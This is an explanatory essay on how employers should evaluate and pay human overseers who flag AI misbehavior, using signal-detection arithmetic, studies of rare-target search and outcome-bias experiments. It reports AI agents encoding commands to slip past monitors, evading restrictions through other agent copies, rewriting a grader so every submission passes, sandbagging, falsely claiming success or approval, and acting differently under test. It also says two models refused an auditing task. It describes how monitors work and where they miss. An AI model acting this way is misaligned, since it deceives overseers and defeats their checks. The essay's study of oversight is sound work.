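# Rewarding human overseers of AI for sound flags rather than confirmed findings

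## What overseers flag, and why confirmation misjudges them

Companies that build and run AI systems pay people, called *overseers*, to watch those systems for misbehavior, such as a coding agent slipping past a security restriction or a customer-service model reporting a refund it never issued. Overseers produce *flags*, which are reports that something an AI did may be misbehavior and that someone should check it. Often the check finds nothing wrong, so an employer has to decide how to evaluate and pay people whose careful work regularly ends in a false alarm. Overseers learn to keep quiet when they are unsure if they are paid only for flags that an investigation upholds, but paying for every flag fills the investigators' queue with trivia.

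*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. It counts flagging a case as an intervention, along with correcting an output or halting a process. Many overseers have no authority to halt anything, so flagging is the main way they can intervene.

### Three jobs

A red-teamer deliberately looks for failures. For example, she might give a coding agent a task that needs a permission, delay the permission, and watch whether the agent waits or finds a way around it. She built the situation herself, so she can run it again when she sees something odd.

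A monitor reviews what AI agents do in real use. Software scans the agents' transcripts (step-by-step records of the instructions an agent received, what it did and often the reasoning it wrote down) and selects a few for the monitor to read. He decides whether each deserves an investigation. He cannot rerun the session, and the engineer who started it may not be available to answer questions.

An annotator labels outputs one after another against written guidelines. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied a similar task in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave specialists in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on areas where they had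 learned the AI was weak.

These jobs differ in how much evidence an overseer can gather before raising a flag. A red-teamer can often demonstrate a suspected problem, which an annotator with 15 seconds cannot do. Investigators will therefore probably uphold more of the red-teamer's flags, even if both are equally careful.

### From suspicion to verdict

After an overseer raises a flag, someone triages it by deciding how serious it looks and whether anyone should spend time on it. If so, investigators reconstruct what happened by pulling logs, asking who had authorized what, and perhaps trying to reproduce the behavior. They then judge the flag confirmed, refuted or unresolved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out much the same sequence for critical safety incidents and adds external reporting.

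People designing a pay scheme can easily forget that some verdicts stay unresolved. Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behavior, publishes notable cases of agents acting on the public internet, and some of these remain unresolved. One entry from October 2026 in its *Incident Investigations* describes what may be an agent searching historical newspapers across five archives, but the model and its operator are unknown. Another confirms that several models tried to get past website registration and bot checks during benchmark runs, but not that any of them succeeded.

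OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents shows the path from AI monitor to human reviewer at scale. When the company described the system in March 2026, it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among OpenAI's most powerful models. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its calls to outside tools and its written reasoning, and graded what it found by severity. The more severe cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. The behavior it caught included encoding commands to get them past monitors and calling other copies of the agent to get around restrictions. By then, OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

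OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employees' reports and found that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, and more. That is reassuring about ordinary misbehavior, but employees report only what they happen to notice. The comparison gives little information about behavior that both they and the monitor would miss, such as an agent's deliberate attempt to hide.

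By late October 2026 the system had grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI had also been changing how it handled reports from people. In September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how OpenAI tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment, and was published with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also rolling out a new internal process for raising safety issues.

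### Four possible results

An overseer either flags a piece of behavior or does not, and the behavior was in fact either misbehavior or acceptable, whatever the verdict, so there are four possible results.

Figures from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) can fill them in. The paper is about "false successes", where an AI agent claims to have finished a task that it has not finished. One experiment used a simple statistical detector to rank transcripts by suspicion and flagged the top 10% for human review. Half of those flags were false alarms, yet the detector caught 72% of all the false successes. For every 1,000 transcripts, those percentages imply roughly the following:

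| | Misbehavior | Acceptable behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Hit: 50 | False alarm: 50 |
| **Not flagged** | Miss: 19 | Correct silence: 881 |

The *base rate* is the share of all reviewed cases that contain real misbehavior, here 69 in 1,000, or about 7%. The *flagging threshold* is the probability of misbehavior above which an overseer flags a case. It can range from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

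Moving the threshold trades false alarms against misses. When the same detector flagged only the top 5% of transcripts, it caught 51% of the false successes. Per 1,000 transcripts, that is about 35 hits, 15 false alarms and 34 misses. If investigators always reached the right answer, the *confirmation rate*, meaning the share of flags they uphold, would rise from 50% to about 70%, but the number of misses would nearly double. So an overseer can improve their confirmation rate just by flagging fewer transcripts, without becoming more skilled. Whether they should flag fewer depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and simple formulas can turn that comparison into a threshold.

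The base rate matters at least as much, and no overseer controls it. Suppose the detector at its 10% setting were used in a workplace where only one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehavior. With the same ability to tell good transcripts from bad, it would make 720 hits and around 54,000 false alarms in a million transcripts, and its confirmation rate would drop from 50% to a little over 1%. Base rates differ between human overseers too. A monitor who reads only what four layers of software have passed up sees a much higher base rate than an annotator who labels a random sample, so ranking the two by confirmation rate would mostly reflect which transcripts they were given.

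The outcomes in the bottom row of the table are also hard to observe, because investigators look into flags but rarely into cases the overseer didn't flag. A miss usually stays invisible unless the misbehavior later causes damage, and a correct decision not to flag leaves nothing to count. An employer who tallies confirmed findings therefore sees only some of the cases in one of the table's four cells.

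### Sound flags

An employer would like to reward the judgment behind a flag. A *sound flag* is one that the evidence available at the time justified, whatever a later check finds. A *confirmed finding* is a flag that a later investigation upholds. The two often coincide, but four short cases show how they can differ.

A monitor reads a transcript in which the system refuses an agent's request to upload a file. The agent then rewrites the upload command in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and runs it. The monitor flags the session and quotes both steps. The flag is sound, and investigators confirm it when they find that the agent was evading the restriction.

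If the transcript and the flag were the same, but the investigators discovered that an engineer had approved the upload in a private message and that the receiving tool accepts only base64, the flag would be refuted. It would still be just as sound, because the monitor had no access to the message and nothing in the record pointed to it.

A second monitor flags any transcript that contains base64, without reading the rest. One of these transcripts contains a real evasion, so the flag is confirmed even though it was careless. Another flag is just as careless but is refuted, because the agent was encoding an icon for a web page, as the first line of its instructions had told it to.

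An employer that pays for confirmed findings pays the first monitor in one case but not the other, even though the work is identical. It also pays the second monitor for a habit that the employer should want to stop.

A sound flag must be more than sincere. OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith, and it expects managers to support people in speaking up "especially when they're unsure or uncomfortable". Good faith is the right test for protection, since nobody should be punished for an honest mistake. It is too weak a test for reward, because a monitor who flags every base64 string may be entirely sincere.

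### What confirmation measures besides judgment

The most obvious problem with rewarding confirmed findings is luck. Suppose an overseer raises five sound flags, each with a 30% chance of turning out to be real misbehavior, and investigators always find the truth. There is about a one in six chance that none will be confirmed, and about the same chance that three or more will be. Two equally skilled overseers can easily end a quarter with results this far apart, and a manager who looks only at results will think one is excellent and the other a nuisance. Managers are prone to this mistake even when they can see the overseers' reasoning, because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when the result says nothing more about its quality.

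Whether an overseer's flag is confirmed also depends on who checks it, and evidence from medicine suggests how much this can matter. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians sorted readings from patients monitored at home by urgency. The share they called emergencies ranged from 0.8% for one reviewer to 16% for another, or 2 cases versus 40 in 250 samples. When clinicians saw the same sample again, they agreed with their own earlier answer 75.8% of the time on average. Investigating an AI agent is a different task, and investigators with more time and fuller logs may well be more consistent. But people also disagree about AI transcripts. After hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, one of OpenAI's agents started sending back instructions to delete security keys. OpenAI judged this closer to extreme confusion than to a serious attempt at manipulation, while some outside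 readers of the same transcript thought the agent was trying to make the messages stop.

Many flags also never get a proper investigation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that AI companies have disclosed. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and after automated filtering, people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The paper also reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions were escalated for review. These are flags from software, and a company may well give more attention to a flag from an employee. But human reviewers are scarce, and when a flag waits in a queue until somebody closes it, "not confirmed" means only that nobody properly investigated it.

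Confirmation rates can rank a less accurate overseer above a more accurate one. Suppose 60% of one overseer's flags concern real misbehavior, investigators take up half of her flags, and they prove the misbehavior in 70% of the real cases they take up. Her confirmation rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. A colleague is right only 40% of the time, but he works on a product where investigators take up every flag and can prove 90% of the real cases, so his confirmation rate is 36%.

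Some misbehavior is harder to prove because it leaves little trace. A deleted database is easy to spot, but when an agent quietly does a worse job than it could, the result looks like ordinary mediocre work. Sometimes even the person harmed does not notice, so an investigator who asked them would hear that nothing was wrong. OpenAI has described a method in which AI models reread real conversations and infer from users' reactions that something went wrong, including in cases where the users were unaware of it.

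Trying to reproduce the behavior may not settle whether a flag was right either. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognizing tests, and that they act differently when they recognize one. A red-teamer could see something alarming once, fail to reproduce it in twenty tries, and still have been right. Failure to reproduce such behavior is therefore weak evidence against the flag. A scheme that pays for confirmation steers overseers away from looking for this behavior and toward small infractions that are easy to prove.

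### The case for results

A serious objection is that an employer who ignores results can't tell whether an overseer has any skill. An overseer can quote the transcript accurately, weigh the innocent explanations and state a sensible level of confidence, and may still do no better than chance at telling misbehavior from ordinary clutter. People who grade reasoning can reward fluent writing, or reasoning that resembles their own. Standards of good evidence also depend partly on past results. Overseers know that a base64 command is suspicious right after a refusal but not in a web-design task, partly because of what past investigations found.

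Gaube and colleagues also assess the effectiveness of oversight by its results, judging whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. That standard is sensible for a whole system of oversight but works poorly for one person, and their own analysis helps explain why. On their account, success at detecting errors depends on the overseer's capability, but also on how detectable the errors are and how well the available interventions work, neither of which is a quality of the overseer.

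The objection has more force for a long record than for a single flag. Bad luck easily explains five flags with none confirmed, but not a hundred that were all thoroughly investigated and refuted while colleagues on the same queue had one in five upheld. A record like that gives the employer evidence about the overseer's judgment, even if the flags read well.

Results can also come from cases whose answers are already known, so that they don't depend on overstretched investigators. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways it evaluates its monitoring software. An employer can test people the same way by adding cases with known answers to their ordinary work without telling them.

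## Setting the flagging threshold and matching pay to it

Suppose an overseer reads 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain misbehavior. She catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest, which most employers would call good work. She will raise 9 correct flags and about 500 false alarms. Even if investigators never make a mistake, they will confirm fewer than 2% of her flags.

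Some misbehavior is more common than that. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe overstatement of success in about as many. Zhang's cases include agents that merged code without authorization or falsely claimed a reviewer's approval. If 2% of the 10,000 transcripts were bad, the same overseer would raise 180 correct flags and 490 false alarms, and investigators would confirm 27% of her flags. An employer looking for deliberate sabotage should expect a much lower base rate, since OpenAI found no real case in tens of millions of sessions.

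The same arithmetic applies when AI models do the reading. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts of AI agents working on test tasks from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In October 2025, METR had human reviewers label some of these transcripts for misbehavior and measured how well AI auditors found the same cases. Hall and Thompson reran that test with METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused the task.

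When Hall and Thompson allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers about this case. The sandbagging result is harder to interpret because researchers typically created the test cases by telling models to sabotage a task, then editing the instruction out of the models' reasoning. Sandbagging by a model that wasn't told to do it might look different.

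Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They concluded that the models they tested could not feasibly catch nearly every case but were extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The estimate is easier because an analyst can subtract the false alarms without knowing which flags are false. In the example with a 2% base rate, the overseer flags 6.7% of all transcripts. Subtracting her 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the gap between 90% and 5% gives the 2% base rate. This stops working when misbehavior is very rare. With only 10 bad transcripts in 10,000, she would raise about 508 flags, compared with 500 if there were no misbehavior, and a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate would outweigh that difference.

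### The organization's threshold

Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost and on what a miss costs. Let *p* be the probability that a transcript contains misbehavior, given everything the overseer can see. If he flags it and the behavior was acceptable, the organization wastes a check, at a cost of C_FA. If he says nothing and it was misbehavior, the organization suffers a miss, at a cost of C_miss. The expected cost of flagging is therefore (1 − *p*) × C_FA, and the expected cost of silence is *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

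*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a wasted check costs 1 and a miss costs 19, the organization should want a flag whenever the probability of a problem is above 1/20, or 5%. C_miss is the harm from a miss minus the cost of the check needed to prevent it. If a check costing 1 would have prevented harm worth 20, C_miss is 19.

An organization will probably need several thresholds, because some kinds of misbehavior do far more damage than others. If falsely reporting that a test passed does 4 times as much harm as a wasted check, the threshold is 20%. If copying security keys to an outside server does 999 times as much, it is 0.1%. The threshold also falls when checks take less effort. A few minutes of triage can close many false alarms. If triage settles most of them with a tenth of the effort of a full investigation, the 5% threshold falls to about 0.5%.

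The threshold applies to the probability that a transcript is bad, which depends on the base rate, so an overseer needs stronger evidence to reach it when misbehavior is rarer. If 10 in 10,000 transcripts are bad (0.1%), the odds before reading are 1 to 999. To reach a threshold of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, the overseer needs evidence that is about 53 times as likely to appear in a bad transcript as in a good one. With a base rate of 2%, evidence 2.6 times as likely is enough. A strange-looking command might easily justify a flag when the base rate is 2% but fall far short when it is 0.1%.

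*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes human oversight with signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell misbehavior from acceptable behavior, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the person requires before flagging. A count of errors mixes the two. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in the same way and add that poor attention, motivation or training can make overseers miss visible cues.

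Two overseers can make the same number of errors while using quite different criteria for flagging. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises this problem about people who work with AI advice. Suppose one overseer makes 5 misses and 15 false alarms, while another makes 15 misses and 5 false alarms, for 20 errors each. If a miss is 19 times as bad for the organization as a false alarm, the first overseer's errors are as bad as 110 false alarms and the second's are as bad as 290.

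The table below shows what happens when the overseer from the opening example keeps the same sensitivity but changes her criterion. It assumes that the strength of evidence follows one bell curve for good transcripts and another of equal width for bad ones. This is the standard textbook model, but it is only a rough guide to real transcripts. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 19.

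| She flags when the probability is above | Bad transcripts caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 156 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 24 | 111 |
| 0.17% (her original setting) | 9 | 500 | 519 |
| Flags everything | 10 | 9,990 | 9,990 |

At her original setting, she costs the organization more than an overseer who never flags anything. She is as perceptive as before, but she flags transcripts when the chance that they are bad is as low as one in 600, which wastes investigators' time at these prices. Her best setting at these prices catches about half of the bad transcripts. If the organization can't accept that, it has to improve her sensitivity, for example by giving her fuller logs, or make the checks cheaper.

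Many monitors read transcripts that software has already sorted. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person working with an automated alarm, and in that model the best policy is to use a lower criterion after an alert than without one. Suppose the software catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and the monitor finds evidence that the software did not use. To reach the 5% flagging threshold, he needs evidence about 3 times as likely in a bad transcript as in a good one if there was an alert, and about 500 times as likely if there wasn't.

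### The overseer's threshold

An overseer who cares about pay will compare different costs. Suppose the organization pays her *a* for each flag that investigators confirm, deducts *b* for each one they do not, and pays nothing for silence. A flag with probability *p* of being right earns her *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b* on average, so flagging pays when

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The deduction *b* can also be non-monetary, as when a manager shows annoyance at every false alarm or a performance review lists unconfirmed flags.

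If *a* and *b* are equal, her threshold is 50%. The organization in the example wants to hear about every suspicion above 5%, so she will withhold those between 5% and 50%. In the table, this cuts the number of bad transcripts she catches from 5.4 to 1.8 but raises her confirmation rate from 18% to about 74%.

If *b* is zero, her threshold is also zero. Any suspicion has some chance of earning *a*, so it pays to flag every one. Investigators then receive a flood of flags, limited only by the effort of writing them.

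The two thresholds match when *b*/*a* = C_FA/C_miss. With the costs above, the deduction for each unconfirmed flag is one nineteenth of the reward, for example $10 against a reward of $190. The deduction is small because the organization wants her to flag even weak suspicions, most of which will turn out to be wrong.

Unpaid time spent writing up flags can raise an overseer's threshold above the intended one. If each write-up takes time worth *w* to her, whatever the result, her threshold becomes (*b* + *w*)/(*a* + *b*). If that time is worth $10, she would need a probability of 10% rather than 5% to flag. An employer can avoid this by paying for write-up time and not setting a transcript quota that leaves no time for it.

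These formulas assume that investigators always find the truth. Suppose instead that they confirm only a share *s* of the real cases, and never confirm a false alarm. A flag then has a probability of *s* × *p* of earning the reward, and the overseer's threshold rises to

*b* / (*s* × (*a* + *b*))

If investigators confirm half of the real cases, the overseer with matched pay waits for a 10% chance that a case is real before flagging it, and if they confirm a third, she waits for 15%. A share as low as a third is quite possible when the investigation relies on software. In a 2026 experiment with three saboteur models, Anthropic's automated auditing agent found only one of them. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behavior.

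Equal stakes work much worse when investigators miss many real cases. If they confirm half of the real cases, an overseer with equal *a* and *b* should flag only when she is certain. If they confirm fewer than half, flagging isn't worth it even when she is certain.

The organization's own threshold may also rise when investigators miss real cases. If an unproven flag is no more useful to the organization than no flag, the two thresholds rise together under matched pay. But an unproven flag often has some value. A team might restrict the agent's permissions anyway, or connect the flag with a similar one a month later. The overseer's threshold then rises further than the organization's, so the deduction has to shrink. To bring her threshold back to 5% when investigators confirm half of the real cases, the organization would have to deduct one thirty-ninth of the reward instead of one nineteenth.

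Flags that nobody investigates are easier to handle. If they neither raise nor lower the overseer's pay, her expected gain and expected loss from flagging shrink in the same proportion, so her threshold stays the same. Counting them as failures does harm because it raises her threshold.

### How people respond to rare targets and rewards

The formulas describe someone who knows the probabilities and maximizes income. Psychologists have tested something close to this by having people search pictures for rare targets and varying the rewards. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports four online experiments, each planned for 36 people. Participants kept three possible targets in mind and looked for whichever one might be present, under a time limit. When the rarer targets earned more points, participants found them faster and missed fewer than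 when all the targets earned the same. But rarity still had a stronger effect than the rewards.

The stakes in those experiments were only entries to a £25 lottery, and larger rewards might have done more. Earlier results that Hadjipanayi and colleagues review are mixed. Navalpakkam and colleagues found that higher rewards could restore the detection of rare targets, and that people combined value and frequency almost ideally. Other researchers' results contradict this. An employer can expect pay to move overseers' thresholds in the right direction, but can't count on a deduction of one nineteenth to produce a threshold of exactly 5%.

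Rarity alone makes people miss many more targets. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the first study of the effect in visual search found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Some of this increase is correct under the formulas, because a rarer target requires stronger evidence. Raising the criterion becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

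*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People required much more evidence when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift did not reliably differ between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The true average is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. Few studies used base rates below 1%, and searching a picture takes far less time than reading an agent's transcript.

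Participants became even more reluctant to report a target when researchers told them after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant reminders of how rare targets are strengthen the habit of answering no. An overseer who gets a message each time investigators close one of her flags as a false alarm may well become more reluctant to flag too. Periodic summaries did not have this effect, though all the evidence on them comes from a single publication.

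Without feedback, an annotator who rarely sees a real deception might start applying the label to ordinary exaggeration. In some experiments, people who sorted items into categories without learning the right answers widened a category as clear examples of it became rarer. This hasn't reliably happened in visual search, but annotation under loosely worded guidelines is probably more like sorting than searching.

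The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

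Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success with a similar method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. For about half of the students, they mixed 50 extra displays into 250 ordinary ones. Every extra display contained a T, and the students were shown where it was afterwards. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. They also took longer to decide that a display had no T, so part of the benefit may have come from looking more carefully. Airports already do something similar, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners when they have spotted one.

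*Seeded cases* are cases with known answers that an employer hides among an overseer's ordinary work. They might help AI overseers in the same way, but only if they cover the kinds of misbehavior the employer cares about. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, and the extra displays mainly helped people find whichever letter appeared in them more often. Similarly, seeding a queue with obvious evasions of security restrictions may not help an overseer notice an agent that is quietly doing poor work.

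### Paying people to look

An overseer has to read a transcript carefully before she can suspect anything. The ratio of *b* to *a* determines when she flags, but *a* also has to be large enough to make the reading worth her effort. If she values the effort of careful reading at $5 per transcript, and one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehavior, a confirmed finding has to earn her at least $5,000 for reading to be worthwhile. The matched deduction would then be about $263 for every false alarm. Few people would want an income that depended so much on chance, and an employer would have to pay extra to those who accepted it.

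The problem gets worse as AI systems improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call it the human-AI contracting paradox: the less often an AI makes mistakes, the more it costs to keep people checking it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a rational manager might respond by delaying a better system, by trusting the AI and accepting an occasional failure, or even by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It recommends making AI predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. This may help with honest mistakes, but an agent trying to avoid detection has a reason to misbehave where people are not looking.

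Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker receives an AI's answer and can either submit it unchanged or make an effort to find errors in it. If the employer pays a fixed amount for each correct answer, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Once errors are rare enough, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the same effort cost at least ten times as much. More elaborate rules can slow this growth, but no rule based only on the accuracy of the final answers can stop it.

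This is because such an employer mostly pays the worker for answers that the AI got right. An employer who pays only for confirmed findings avoids that waste, but must still raise the reward for each finding as findings become rarer, which leads to the $5,000 reward.

Yin and colleagues solve the problem by planting errors. The employer deliberately corrupts a small, random share of the AI's answers and pays a bonus when the worker corrects one. A rational worker then increases her effort until

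(share planted) × (value of the bonus) × (extra chance of catching an error) = (extra cost of effort)

where the last two terms refer to a small increase in effort. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the equation, so a better AI no longer weakens the incentive. If the employer in the example planted known misbehavior in 2% of transcripts, careful reading would pay for itself with a bonus of about $250 per planted case rather than $5,000 per real one.

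This works only if overseers cannot tell planted cases from ordinary ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce unnatural errors, or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Reused mistakes look natural but are in limited supply, and an organization that has just started monitoring may have very few confirmed incidents.

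Paying for effort directly is riskier, as *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 180 people. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or solve it themselves. Solving takes effort, so someone weighing only pay against effort should sometimes accept an answer from an AI that is less accurate than they are. If solving takes effort they value at a penny, and a correct answer earns six pence more than a wrong one, accepting is rational even when the AI is up to about 17 percentage points less accurate.

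One group earned 6p for any correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a bonus of 3p for solving an image correctly themselves. The third also earned 3p, with a bonus of 6p available only where the AI's confidence was low. The results were:

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
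| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people far more willing to work independently, but paying for independent work on every image slightly reduced accuracy. Many participants in that group chose to solve an image and then submitted the answer the AI had already given, just to collect the bonus. Paying for visible effort in flagging could likewise lead people to pad reports with weak flags. The targeted bonus directed effort to where it was useful, but participants who were offered it reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer images.

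For an overseer who reads transcripts after an AI monitor, the equivalent would be to pay more for independent review where the monitor is unsure. This works only if the monitor's confidence is reliable. If the monitor is confidently wrong about some kind of misbehavior, the bonus steers overseers away from the cases where it occurs.

### When the overseer's estimate is wrong

Even perfectly matched pay will fail if the overseer's estimate of *p* is too low. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error with 106 freelancers. They judged GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers told them that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% of the answers were correct. After reading each answer, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question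 online.

On average, research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. They chose the correct answer about 74% of the time, roughly what they would have achieved by always agreeing with the model. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. But they were not experts, and evidence of a mistake was often hard for them to find, so not finding any should have reassured them very little.

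A monitor can make the same mistake with an agent that usually behaves well. Suppose a suspicious transcript has a 10% chance of containing misbehavior, but the monitor searches the logs, finds nothing conclusive and puts the chance at 3%. If the scheme is designed to produce flags at 5% or above, he will stay silent and believe he is following it. The employer could compensate by raising the reward or cutting the deduction, but colleagues whose estimates were accurate would then submit more weak flags.

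Improving the estimate is a more direct remedy. *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the same paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also describes an experiment in which participants who read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. An overseer could likewise write down the best case for misbehavior and the best innocent explanation before settling on a probability.

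## How knowing the result distorts the evaluation of a flag

An employer who wants to reward sound flags needs somebody to judge whether the evidence justified each one. This grader often starts after the investigation and already knows the verdict. Experiments since the 1980s suggest that knowing the verdict will change the grade, even if the grader has all the evidence the overseer had and agrees that the verdict should not count.

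### The surgery experiments

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in another.

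The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions were to evaluate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. They gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good result added 0.70 points to the rating.

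Every student saw both versions of each case, spaced as far apart as possible. Many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which helps explain why students rated both versions the same in 46% of pairs. They rated the successful decision higher in 44% of pairs and the failed one higher in 9%.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had favored successes, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

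Four more studies varied the decisions and the questions:

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher |
| 3 | 40 | Cash gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 2.9 points higher |
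| | | The physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 3.4 points higher |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | More willing after wins, less after losses |

A physician might have known something the students did not, but the cash gambles ruled out such hidden knowledge because a fair roulette wheel settled each one. Participants also learned what would have happened under the other choice. They rated a person who turned down a gamble about 5 points lower if the gamble would have paid more. Similarly, an overseer who sensibly decides not to flag a transcript will probably be judged more harshly if the agent later causes damage.

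In the fifth study, participants sometimes preferred the worse decision maker. They read about a student who chose which of two decks to draw a card from and won $20 for a red card and nothing for a black one. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In some versions the student tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is mostly black, but not after a red one. When the student switched after a red card and won again, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student switched after a black card and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

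In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered repeat of part of the first study with 692 people recruited online. They used only the heart case and showed each person a single version of it, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating. Participants had to answer questions about the case correctly before continuing, including one about the operation's death rate. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations.

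These gaps are larger than those in the original study for the same case, but the sizes are hard to compare because the designs differ. The replication also used only one medical scenario. It does show that the original effect was not due to the small sample of 20 students or to participants seeing both versions.

Most participants in Aiyer and colleagues' replication said that results should count, whereas most of the people Baron and Hershey asked said that they should not. Only 44 people in the replication said that results should not count, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Many graders may therefore think it proper to mark down a refuted flag, and those who disagree will probably do it anyway.

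### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People who know a result also tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe his experiments, he told people how an event had turned out and asked what probability others would have given that result without knowing it. The answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

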